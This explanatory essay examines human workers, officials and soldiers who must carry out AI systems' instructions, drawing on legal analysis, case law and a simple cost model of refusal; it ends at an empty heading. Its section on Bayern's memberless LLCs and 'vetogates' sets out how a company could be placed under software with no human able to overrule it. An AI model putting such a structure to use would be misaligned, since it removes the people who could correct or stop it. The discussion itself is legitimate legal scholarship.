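# When an AI directs human officers who cannot refuse its instructions

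## What it means to be unable to refuse an AI's instructions

Employers, public agencies and armed forces use AI systems to advise the people who work for them and, increasingly, to direct them. These systems may assign jobs to drivers, select travellers for a police officer to search, or instruct a clerk to reject a claim. The use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers, as managers used to do, is called algorithmic management. Some people who receive these instructions can refuse one they think is wrong, but others in practice cannot, because of a law, a contract, a performance target or the fear of losing work.

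Here, "officer" means anyone whose job is to carry out instructions on an organisation's behalf, from a company director to a courier. A binding instruction is one from an AI system that the officer must follow or be penalised. People disagree about how officers come to be in this position, what organisations lose and gain by putting them there, and whether the law should guarantee a right to refuse.

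### A claims officer and a mistaken denial

In an invented example, Hanna Brandt handles household claims for an insurer. An AI system reads each file, decides the claim and drafts the letter. Brandt checks the address, presses a button marked "issue" and calls the customer. The system instructs her to deny a claim for a burst pipe on the grounds that the policy had lapsed. Brandt sees from the bank statement in the file that the customer paid the premium two days before the pipe burst. The insurer posted the payment late, and the system relied on the posting date.

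She could refuse, meaning decline to carry out the instruction, by not pressing the button. This may not help the customer. If the system passes idle files to the next free colleague after four hours, the denial still goes out by lunchtime under someone else's name.

Brandt could also override the system by changing "deny" to "pay", so that the insurer acts on her decision instead. For this she needs a field on the screen that she has permission to edit. An insurer could grant that permission and still rule out refusal. Suppose staff may pick any outcome from a menu but must close every file by the end of the shift. Brandt could then pay this claim, but if every outcome on the menu looked wrong to her, she could not decline to choose one.

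Human review is a later check of an automated decision by a person who can change it. The customer usually initiates it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, European law gives the user of an automated system a right to obtain human intervention in its decision. Review might reverse the denial of the burst-pipe claim three months later, but Brandt will already have issued that denial, and the customer's right to human intervention does not give Brandt the same right.

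She can also complain to a supervisor, a union or a regulator, but the instruction stays in force while she waits for an answer. If the insurer cuts her shifts because she complained, that is retaliation, which means penalizing a worker for refusing, overriding or reporting an instruction.

Finally, she can resign, as most civilian employees can, but someone who is free to resign can still be forced to act at work. If Brandt resigns, she loses her income and the denial goes out anyway. A right to refuse would let her decline this one act and keep the job.

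### Four sources of binding

The clearest reason a person may be unable to refuse is a legal duty to obey, which soldiers and many officials have. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, judged that a computer warning of American missiles was probably a false alarm. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people inside automated decisions, recounts that he decided against a forceful response, contrary to his orders, and waited anxiously for twenty minutes before he learned that he was right. His human superiors had given him those orders, and the computer's warning only triggered them. Often it is unclear whether such a duty exists. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) asks whether a border police officer must treat an algorithm's match as a tip to investigate or may ignore it, and the answer depends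 on the jurisdiction.

A contract or company rule can prevent officers from refusing, just as a statute can. Brandt's insurer could write into its staff handbook that claims officers must issue decisions as the system produces them. Changing a decision would then be a disciplinary matter, however good Brandt's reasons.

When an officer is held to a target or rating, no rule forbids departing from the system, but the officer is worse off for doing so. The insurer might reduce Brandt's bonus as her overrides increase. Wagner describes Facebook's outsourced content moderators, who typically had a few seconds for each item while a second algorithm checked their decisions for consistency. Gig platforms can use the acceptance rate, which is the share of offered jobs that a worker accepts, as the platform counts it. They can back it with the threat of deactivation, which means closing or suspending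 the worker's account and so ending the work.

An officer may also be unable to refuse because the interface offers no other option. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), a paper on people who only appear to decide, gives the example of a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who turns a driver away for bringing proof of insurance on a phone instead of on paper. The clerk has no authority to override the rule, though the driver sees a human face and supposes that a good argument might work. In Crootof and colleagues' version, the clerk can only answer "that's all the computer will let me do". Designers sometimes remove the option deliberately and for good reason. Crootof and colleagues note that some flight software does not let pilots override certain commands when the time to react is very short.

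An interface by itself can stop a clerk from overriding the AI but not from refusing, since nobody can make the clerk press the key. Refusing becomes difficult when a contract or performance target penalizes doing nothing. The sources of the inability to refuse therefore tend to work together, and a reform aimed at one of them may change little. For example, a new "disagree" button would be of little use to Brandt if every press lowered her bonus.

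### Formal and practical inability

An officer is formally unable to refuse an AI's instructions when a law, a rule or a permission setting gives her no option to refuse. She is practically unable to refuse when she formally has that option but cannot use it because of the penalty, a lack of time or a lack of information.

Wagner's border police are the standard example of practical inability. An algorithm scores airline passengers from booking records and social media data, and officers decide whom to search. Although they are free in theory to ignore the algorithm, Wagner argues that in practice they search whomever it suggests, partly because their forces use each search to test whether the system works. They also have little time to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, 12 seconds on average according to the European border agency Frontex. The officers remain personally liable for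 mistakes, while the software's developers are not. Wagner's explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence that officers follow every lead is thin, because it comes from conversations with informed people rather than a count of searches declined.

Doctors face a different pressure in many American states, which require them to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs. The company behind the algorithm insists that its risk score is no substitute for a diagnosis, but Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. No rule requires the doctor to follow the score. Petrov was in the reverse position, since his orders ruled out what he did but he was able to do it anyway.

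Wagner calls a system "quasi-automated" when the person in it is a rubber stamp, and offers seven signs to look for:

- how little time the person has;
- how poorly qualified they are for the task;
- how much liability falls on them;
- how little support they get;
- how far they must adapt to the system instead of it to them;
- whether they lack relevant information;
- whether they lack authority to change the decision, or have it and hardly ever use it.

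The last sign is ambiguous on its own, because a person who almost never disagrees with a machine may be powerless, or the machine may almost always be right.

People may fail to stop a system even when they have both the authority and the technical means, two things that *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats separately. Its first example is a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and whose clothing caught in the steps. Anyone there could have pressed the marked stop button and had the authority to do so, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he later died. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, informational, economic and societal cases mostly lacked legal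 or institutional authority, while physical cases mostly lacked technical capacity. These incidents concern halting a whole system, so they bear on Brandt's case only by analogy, but hers would fall among the economic harms, where somebody could have stepped in but nobody had clear authority to.

### How advice turns into direction

Most organisations would describe their own arrangement as the reverse, with the AI advising and a person deciding. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, divides responsibilities by department. An agent may prepare the check on an invoice, for example, but finance is responsible for the booking and the payment. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) divide them by risk. Software may handle data entry alone and propose decisions under human supervision in medium-risk cases such as content moderation, but in surgery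 or weapons it may only support a person who makes the final decision. They also require that the human choice take effect, so if a doctor disputes a diagnosis, the system must accept the correction and act on it.

This is usually called having a human in the loop, which means that a person must act or approve before an automated decision takes effect. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) contrasts it with a human on the loop, who watches a system that runs by itself and may intervene. Scholars disagree about how much power the term implies. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues require that the person have some meaningful influence over the particular case. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision, effective or not, because lawmakers often put people in that role without checking that they can do the job. Although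 no letter goes out until Brandt presses the button, she is in the loop only under Crootof and colleagues' definition.

An AI adviser can come to direct staff without anyone ordering them to obey it. Suppose that in the first year of the insurer's system, Brandt reads each file and forms a view before she looks at the recommendation. Because the recommendations are usually sound, her manager doubles her caseload, and she starts with the recommendation instead. The insurer then requires a written reason when she departs from it, but not when she agrees. A dashboard starts to show how many times each officer has departed from a recommendation. Eventually hardly anyone uses the "change outcome" field, so the next version of the software omits it. Each step is defensible management, but by the end the system makes the decisions and Brandt carries them out in letters that still bear her name.

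Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong, speeds this up, but it differs from being unable to refuse. An officer with automation bias could refuse but doesn't think to. An observer who sees only that she pressed the button can't tell whether she was able to refuse.

### What the person is there to do

Whether it matters that Brandt cannot refuse depends on why the insurer has her there. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, often several at once, and state what power three of them need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into them but no power to change them. For someone who is there only to bear liability, a "powerless presence" may be enough. The other entries below are inferences from their descriptions of the roles.

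| Role | What the person is there to do | Power the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, fit the result to the circumstances, counter bias | Override |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Override, or at least a means of stopping it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into the decision only |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | Disputed |
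| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Override, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | None |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Time, but no say over the result |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | None |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | None |

An officer who can only refuse can do little to correct the AI's mistakes. If Brandt refuses to send a wrongful denial, the claimant still isn't paid, so Brandt needs the power to override the decision, or at least a refusal that sends the file to someone who has that power. Even poor correction can be worth having. When Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud with no human involved, a later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so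 human review may not explain the whole gap.

It is harder to say whether Brandt's telephone call respects the customer's dignity. On one view, contact with a human being is itself a form of respect, so the call would show respect whatever powers she had. On another, the human matters because the customer can tell her things that might change the outcome. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, supports this second, more demanding view for courts and agencies, citing the American case *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that whoever hears a case must decide it. By that standard, a sympathetic call from someone who cannot change the letter gives the customer very little.

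Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held accountable for a decision if she had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without those, she takes the blame for a system she had little control over, a position Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *The Integrator Advantage* similarly warns companies that staff must not become "liability buffers" for bad design.

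An organisation can satisfy most of the reasons for having a person in the loop without letting that person refuse anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop today are stand-ins. Being able to depart from a system does not always help, either. The captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* distrusted a glitchy new navigation system and often ran it in manual mode, not knowing that this switched off safeguards. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

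### The kinds of evidence

Research on officers and AI instructions comes from several fields. Legal analysis can establish who may lawfully give binding orders to whom and where a duty to obey ends, but not how people behave in practice. Theory, mostly from economics and the study of organisations, can explain why an employer might or might not want staff who are able to refuse, though its conclusions depend on its assumptions. Experiments can test whether people obey a machine's orders, but the participants are usually volunteers who risk far less than their livelihood.

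Override data from real workplaces show how often people depart from a system and whether the results improve, but only where the employer permits departures. Case records, such as inquiries and court files, show in detail how a person came to follow a bad output. They over-represent disasters because decisions that go well don't prompt inquiries. Gig-work research documents penalties for refusing across large workforces, often from workers' own accounts because platforms don't share their rules and data. Trials in which a language model manages staff are the most direct test and so far the smallest. Statutes show which rights legislators have granted, but not whether an officer like Brandt could use one without losing her job.

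## Legal analysis: how people can be bound to follow software, and where the duty to obey ends

When software gives an officer an instruction, the law normally treats that instruction as the employer's. Human managers chose the software, and they can countermand its instructions or switch it off. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already permits companies in which nobody has that power.

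### A company that software governs

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners, called members, do not answer personally for its debts. Members can arrange how the company makes decisions almost as they like, in a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps for handing such a company over to software:

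1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company can still own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but software now decides when it does so.

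The operating agreement can hand over control because of what Bayern calls the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) defines this as the principle that a company's founding documents can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the acts of the company. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* points out that software already calculates some business owners' pay using formulas that no human follows in detail, and that the result is enforceable if the operating agreement makes it so. The system needn't be intelligent, as long as someone can prove its output to a court. Bayern has even suggested that a dog could control a company if the agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

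The founder has to withdraw because a sole member could otherwise rewrite the agreement and overrule the software at any time. This leaves the company without members. Under the uniform act on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, though Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement may change. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. One permissive state would be enough, because American courts decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

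A founder who doubts that a memberless company would survive a court challenge could keep the members but make them powerless. Two LLCs could each become the other's only member. Or the founder could appoint 1,000 strangers from across the country as members, write the agreement so that any change needs the approval of 990 of them, and pay 20 of them in advance to vote no. Bayern calls such obstacles "vetogates", a term from the study of legislatures. They have the same effect as the founder's withdrawal but don't rely on a disputed reading of the statutes.

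None of this obliges a person to obey the software. The operating agreement binds the company to the software, while the company's workers owe it whatever their own contracts require. Software can also direct staff without any such structure, as a language model did at the shop Andon Market. But Bayern's technique removes the person higher up who could withdraw a bad instruction.

### Whether the statutes allow it

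Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and LLC statutes generally assign management to members or managers. Scherer also expects courts to reject a memberless LLC as absurd, even where a literal reading of the statute would allow it.

Bayern answers that a definition cannot override a statute's working rules. New York's definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and another section of the same statute provides for companies that have lost their last member. Virginia lets founders create an LLC before it has any members. Bayern concedes that these "shelf" companies, which lawyers register and keep for later use, differ from a company that software runs indefinitely. This concession matters because a legislature that allows a gap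 between owners has not obviously approved a permanent one. The New York wording is better evidence because it sets no upper limit on the gap an agreement may allow.

On absurdity, Bayern asks who would sue and what the court could sensibly order. Suppose a software-run LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who owns it. The neighbours have suffered no legal wrong, and it would be unfair to give the house back to the seller and let the seller keep the money too. The example shows that courts would struggle to undo past transactions. But a court could let the sale stand and still order the company wound up, so the example doesn't refute Scherer's prediction.

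Lynn LoPucki, another critic, objects to the consequences of Bayern's reading of the statutes more than to the reading itself. LoPucki has written that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern leaves that question for another time and notes that legislatures could repeal the relevant provisions.

Outside the United States the technique meets firmer obstacles, which Bayern and colleagues go through country by country.

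| Form | How far software could take over | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| US LLC | Completely, on Bayern's reading | Default time limits on memberless companies, which the agreement can change |
| German GmbH (limited company) | The company can lose its last member, but on the prevailing view only until it dissolves | Only a human may be a director |
| Swiss corporation or LLC | It could run the business | The company needs at least one shareholder or member and at least one human director or managing officer |
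| Swiss foundation | It could run the foundation's activities; foundations never have members | Human trustees, a permissible purpose and permanent government oversight |
| UK company | Not completely | At least one director must be human |
| UK limited liability partnership | Almost completely, if two companies are the partners and adopt the system's acts as the partnership's | The partners must still approve accounts; if both left, a creditor could have the partnership wound up |

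A Swiss director may leave management decisions to an autonomous system, but a court might treat that delegation as unlawful and hold the director liable for the system's decisions as if the director had made them. Bayern and colleagues suggest that the shareholder could promise to cover any claims arising from the director's activity or "passivity". Such a director is there because the law requires a human, and would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's decisions while the shareholder paid the damages.

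### A clause that obliges managers to obey

An operating agreement could also bind human managers directly. Suppose an invented company, Quarry Lane Storage LLC, has this clause in its agreement:

> The Company takes the actions that the System's signed output directs. Each Manager shall carry out every Instruction within 24 hours and has no authority to vary, delay or decline it. A Manager who fails to do so ceases to hold office and forfeits that quarter's fee.

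The system instructs the manager, Tom Reyes, to sell a warehouse for $400,000. Reyes has seen a valuation of $4 million, suspects that somebody left out a zero, and refuses to sign.

A court would probably not force him to. American courts are reluctant to compel people to perform personal services, and if the sale had to go ahead, a judge could authorise somebody else to sign. The dispute would more likely reach court after the clause had taken effect, with Reyes out of office and suing for his fee. The company would have to prove that the system really produced the instruction, and the court would then have to decide whether the clause is enforceable.

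The company would have a good case. Bayern's *Business Law Beyond Business* finds that courts in modern cases tend to limit managers' power in favour of the agreement, and Delaware's LLC statute declares a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. Delaware even lets an agreement remove the fiduciary duties of care and loyalty that managers normally owe a company.

Reyes would have to rely on the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing, which Delaware does not let the parties remove. Judges use it to fill gaps that the parties would have settled had they thought of them. He could argue that no founder would have agreed to a sale at a tenth of the value because of a typing error. But the clause expressly denies him authority to decline an instruction, and courts seldom use an implied promise to contradict an express one, so he might well lose. If Quarry Lane had no members,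 it would also be hard to identify anyone his refusal had protected, apart from its creditors.

The result changes if the system tells Reyes to forge a tenant's signature. Courts do not enforce promises to commit crimes, so he could refuse and challenge the forfeiture. Contract law therefore protects a manager fairly well against illegal instructions, though it offers little protection against instructions that are legal but foolish.

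### Directors and officers must use their own judgement

In an ordinary company, a clause like Quarry Lane's would conflict with a director's duties. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, concludes that directors and senior officers cannot replace their own judgement with AI. They may consult it, but they must examine its output critically, use it in good faith, choose it with reasonable care and ask it only questions within its competence. Corporate statutes in Delaware and Canada protect directors who rely in good faith on certain experts, but Petrin argues that this protection does not cover AI tools. A director who does what the software recommends may therefore be personally liable if the decision goes wrong.

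Section 173 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, but a director does not breach it by acting in a way that the company's constitution authorises. A company could therefore try to get round the requirement by writing deference to an algorithm into its constitution. Its directors would still owe a separate duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence, and following an obviously mistaken instruction would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

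The most direct judicial comments come from an Australian case that was not about AI. In *ASIC v Bekier*, the corporate regulator, ASIC, sued former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment. The Federal Court held on 5 March 2026 that two senior executives had breached their duty of care, according to the Crown Solicitor's Office's *Legal alert*. The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when important papers arrived minutes before it started. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Justice Michael Lee rejected this argument because a board can and must control the information it receives. He accepted that AI might help directors cope with the volume, but added that technology "cannot displace judgment". The law firm JWS (2026) quotes him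 as saying that the director's statutory duty "remains personal". These remarks did not decide the case, so other courts may depart from them.

Petrin draws on two American cases in which people other than company directors relied on algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider an algorithmic risk score at sentencing as long as it remained advisory. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against the supplier of a hiring tool, on the basis that employers had delegated hiring functions to it. The court did not object to the delegation itself. Petrin reads the decision as more permissive than *Loomis*, but acknowledges that it was decided under anti-discrimination law and may not extend to company boards.

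Directors have a duty to judge for themselves, but they can still find it hard to depart from a system's advice. Petrin also thinks that directors may breach their duty by failing to use AI once its use is commonplace and demonstrably improves results. A director who overrules a reliable system and loses money will have to explain why, whereas one who agrees with it can point to its output. The law forbids directors to let advice become direction, but Bayern and colleagues warn that a board can come to defer to an AI as consulting it becomes routine. They propose tracking how often directors justify decisions by citing the AI's output.

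The rule itself may not last. In a May 2026 lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, described the assumption that human directors each bring independent judgement to decisions as "under challenge". Petrin expects AI to become capable enough that having a human "decider" is questionable, and suggests judging managers mainly by the systems and controls they set up. Directors would then answer more for choosing and supervising the software than for each decision.

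Directors' duties give little protection to the staff below them. A board can use its own judgement once, when it decides that claims officers such as Hanna Brandt must follow a system, and leave Brandt no room to use hers. The decision must serve the company's best interests, but Ahern (2026) notes in *Directors’ duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence* that courts rarely enforce this duty and that employees have very little scope to invoke it.

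### Employees who take instructions from AI

An employment contract obliges the employee to follow the employer's instructions, within limits. CMS's *Algorithmic management*, a law firm's guide to the German rules, concludes that an employer may let an AI system give those instructions, because German employment law does not require them to come from a human and the system operates within conditions the employer has set. The system's instructions count as the employer's own. Warehouses already use picking trolleys that direct workers to a shelf and show them what to take, and AI systems choose drivers' routes, petrol stations and breaks.

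The limit comes from section 106 of the German Trade, Commerce and Industry Regulation Act, which requires employers to use "reasonable discretion" when they give instructions. They must weigh the circumstances of the case and the employee's legitimate interests, and in a dispute they have to prove that the instruction was reasonable. An employee need not follow an unreasonable instruction. One division of the Federal Labour Court used to expect employees to obey such an instruction until a court ruled on it, but since 2017 the court has held that they need not.

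The employer's burden is heavier when an AI gives the instructions. A rostering system may record how many parcels are waiting but not that a driver's father is in hospital, so its instructions cannot take that into account. CMS asks whether AI instructions might be unreasonable *per se* for this reason, but does not settle the question. It seems unlikely that they all are. Sending a picker to aisle 14 instead of aisle 12 hardly affects the picker's interests, but a sudden change of shift or depot does. An employer whose system has no information about the worker would have difficulty defending such a change in court.

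The rule would help Brandt less than the driver, because the test weighs her interests against the insurer's, and the instruction to deny the burst-pipe claim harms a customer. She might plead conscience, which German labour courts have counted among the employee's interests. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court accepted that a serious conflict of conscience could justify refusing work, in a case about doctors at a drug company who refused to work on a substance that might keep soldiers fighting after exposure to radiation. But an employee has to explain such a conflict to the employer, and the claims system has no field where Brandt could do so.

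For that reason CMS advises employers to build a "remonstration function" into any AI that gives instructions, so that staff can object to those they consider unreasonable. A German works council, the elected body that represents a workplace's employees, can press for this because it has a right of co-determination over technology capable of monitoring staff. EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and CMS thinks that an ordinary work instruction, such as a delivery route, usually has none.

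An employee who refuses is still taking a risk. If a court later finds the instruction reasonable, she broke her contract by refusing, and she may already have received a warning or lost her job. American employees generally have less protection, since most work "at will" and an employer can dismiss them for refusing even an unreasonable instruction. Many states make an exception for illegal instructions. In *Sabine Pilot v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by a deckhand who claimed his employer had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water, which was a crime. The exception would also apply if an app had given the instruction, because it depends on whether the act is illegal, not on who ordered it.

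### Unlawful orders

Soldiers have the strictest duty to obey, but the law has long limited that duty. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders can escape liability only if he had a legal obligation to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. In 1956, Israeli border police killed dozens of villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home unaware of a curfew. The Israeli military court that heard the case gave the best-known description of the test, holding that unlawfulness flies like a black flag over a manifestly unlawful order.

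Software could also give a plainly criminal order, and the soldier would have the same duty to refuse it. But a targeting system is more likely to produce coordinates and a time. Whether the strike is lawful depends on who is there and how the system identified them, and the soldier may know neither. A soldier can at least ask a human commander what is in the building, and even an evasive answer is informative. If the system gives no reasons and nobody on the radio knows them, the soldier cannot tell an unlawful strike from a lawful one. The duty to refuse remains in force, but it seldom applies because the illegality is seldom manifest.

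It is also uncertain whether a machine's output is an order. German military criminal law defines an order as an instruction that a military *superior* gives to a subordinate, in writing, orally or in some other way. If a commander has told a unit to follow the system, the output probably counts as the commander's order. If no superior has adopted the output, the soldier arguably has no duty to obey it. A soldier who obeys it in good faith may then also lack a defence that he could have raised if a captain had given the order, since Article 33 covers orders "of a Government or of a superior".

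CMS took its term "remonstration" from the procedure German civil servants use for doubtful orders. An official who thinks an order unlawful must raise this with the immediate superior and, if that superior upholds the order, with the next one up. If the second superior confirms it, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for its legality, unless the act would be criminal or violate human dignity. The procedure thus makes a named person take responsibility. If the order comes from software and no superior will confirm or withdraw it, the procedure fails and the official remains responsible. An agency could fix this by naming, for every automated instruction, a superior with the authority to withdraw it and the information to judge it.

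### Dangerous work

Workers have a better-defined right to leave dangerous work. Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization (1981) protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. EU Directive 89/391 bars employers from disadvantaging workers who leave their workstation when danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable.

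The American rule comes from *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers at an Ohio appliance factory refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal regulation that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if they have no reasonable alternative and cannot wait for an inspector. Where possible, they must first have asked the employer to remove the danger. But the regulation does not require the employer to pay for work that the employee refuses to do, and an employee can lose her job if a court later finds her refusal unreasonable.

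This right holds up better than the soldier's duty when software replaces the person giving orders. It depends on what the worker reasonably believes about a danger she can usually see for herself, so she does not need to know how the system reached its decision. If a handheld device sends a warehouse picker into an aisle where the racking is leaning, she can walk away at once.

Her difficulties begin after she stops work. Under Convention 155 she should report the danger to her "immediate supervisor", and under the American rule she should, if she can, ask for a correction. Both are written as if someone will be there to receive the message. The EU directive comes closest to covering the case where nobody is. Employers must ensure that workers who cannot contact the superior responsible can take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger, and must not penalise them for it unless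 they were careless or negligent. Even so, a system that records only movement may log the picker as idle and send her a warning. The warning would be unlawful, but she would have to realise that it resulted from her stopping work, and then contest it.

The right also covers only serious, imminent physical danger. Brandt could use it to leave a burning office but not to refuse to carry out the burst-pipe denial. Many couriers cannot use the EU version, because the directive protects people who work for an employer and platforms often class couriers as self-employed.

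### Professional judgement

Some professions forbid their members to hand over their judgement, even if an employer wants them to. Germany's model professional code for doctors bars them from taking instructions from non-doctors on medical decisions. Although the rule was not written with software in mind, a doctor can cite it against both a diagnostic system and the hospital manager who requires staff to follow it, since neither is a doctor.

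The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers fit less neatly. A lawyer may not let a person who pays or employs her direct her professional judgement, which would cover a law firm that ordered its staff to follow an AI's advice. But a junior lawyer who is unsure whether something is ethical can normally rely on a supervising lawyer's answer without breaking the rules, as long as the question is arguable and the answer is reasonable. An AI system is not a supervising lawyer, so a junior who follows its answer lacks this protection and remains responsible for the mistake.

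Professional duties give a person a reason to refuse an instruction. The employer did not create these duties and cannot waive them, and a person who breaches them can lose their licence. But they do not cover most of the people who take instructions from software. Claims officers, warehouse pickers and couriers generally have no professional code to cite, so they must look to their contracts or to statutes written for AI decisions.

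## Theory: what refusal does in an organisation, and what it costs

The law lets some officers refuse dangerous or criminal instructions, but most lawful instructions remain binding even when they are mistaken. How much this matters depends on what refusal does. Writers on automation, work and AI safety suggest that officers who can refuse may catch errors the system cannot detect, limit the power of whoever controls it, keep responsibility with a person who could have acted otherwise, and protect their own freedom. A refusal can serve one of these functions without the others. If Hanna Brandt refuses and her file passes to a colleague, she has avoided taking part in the error but has not corrected it.

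### Catching errors the system cannot see

An AI system works from the data it receives, and the officer on the spot often knows more, just as a driver can see that the road a navigation app has chosen is flooded. Public administration has long relied on such knowledge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how societies might lose control to AI little by little, points out that officials apply the law with discretion, even where its wording is rigid.

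Refusals also show an organisation where its system is going wrong. If Brandt and five colleagues each refuse to issue a denial in the same week because the insurer posted a payment late, the insurer has good reason to check its posting dates. If all six issue the denials instead, it has to wait for customers to complain, and many never will.

But the system may be right when the officer disagrees with it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. A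 journalist who covered the accident later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but adds that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The accident is therefore evidence against letting people depart from a system when they lack the information to judge it. The operators also overrode the system, which is riskier than refusing to act when a plant can protect itself. In other settings, refusing can be just as harmful as overriding, as when an ambulance crew declines a correct dispatch.

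### When a right to refuse pays

A simple model shows how good an officer's judgement has to be. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that:

- an instruction is wrong with probability *p*;
- the officer refuses a wrong instruction with probability *d* and a right one with probability *f*;
- carrying out a wrong instruction does harm that costs *H*;
- refusing a right instruction costs *C*.

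For each instruction, a right to refuse prevents harm worth *p·d·H* on average and adds mistaken refusals that cost (1 − *p*)·*f·C*. It pays when

*p·d·H* > (1 − *p*)·*f·C*

Let *p* be 0.02, *d* 0.4 and *f* 0.05. Of 1,000 instructions, 20 are wrong and the officer refuses 8 of them. She also refuses 49 of the 980 that are right. Most of her refusals are mistakes, but letting her refuse still reduces the total loss if *H* is more than about 6.1 times *C*. If each mistaken refusal costs the insurer €30 in a supervisor's time, the harm from a wrong instruction must exceed about €184. Wrongly denying a burst-pipe claim would normally do more harm than that, but sending a warehouse picker to the wrong aisle would not.

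The threshold equals the odds that an instruction is right, (1 − *p*)/*p*, multiplied by *f/d*, which measures how poorly the officer tells right instructions from wrong ones.

| Case | How many times *C* the harm must exceed |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 6.1 |
| The system makes a tenth as many errors (*p* = 0.002) | 62 |
| The officer judges better (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.01) | 0.6 |
| The officer refuses at random (*d* = *f*) | 49 |

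A more accurate system thus weakens this argument for refusal, unless the organisation also uses the system for more serious decisions. The officer's judgement may deteriorate at the same time. Elish cites research showing that skills atrophy when automation takes over and that pilots generally become less aware of their situation as automation increases. Records of overrides can help to show how well officers judge in practice.

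The model also doesn't separate the employer's costs from everyone else's. Suppose a wrongful denial costs the customer €4,000 but, because few customers complain, costs the insurer only €100 on average. Allowing refusal then benefits the insurer and its customers taken together, but the insurer is better off forbidding it. Employers therefore can't be relied on to grant a right to refuse wherever it would do more good than harm.

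Refusal also doesn't always prevent the harm. If half the wrong instructions that officers refuse go ahead anyway, because the system passes them to somebody else, the threshold doubles to about 12. But a small obstacle to refusing may help. If officers had to give a written reason, and this cut mistaken refusals from 49 to 10 but justified ones only from 8 to 6, the threshold would fall to about 1.7. The threat of dismissal is a much larger obstacle and could stop justified refusals as well as mistaken ones.

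### Limiting the power of whoever controls the system

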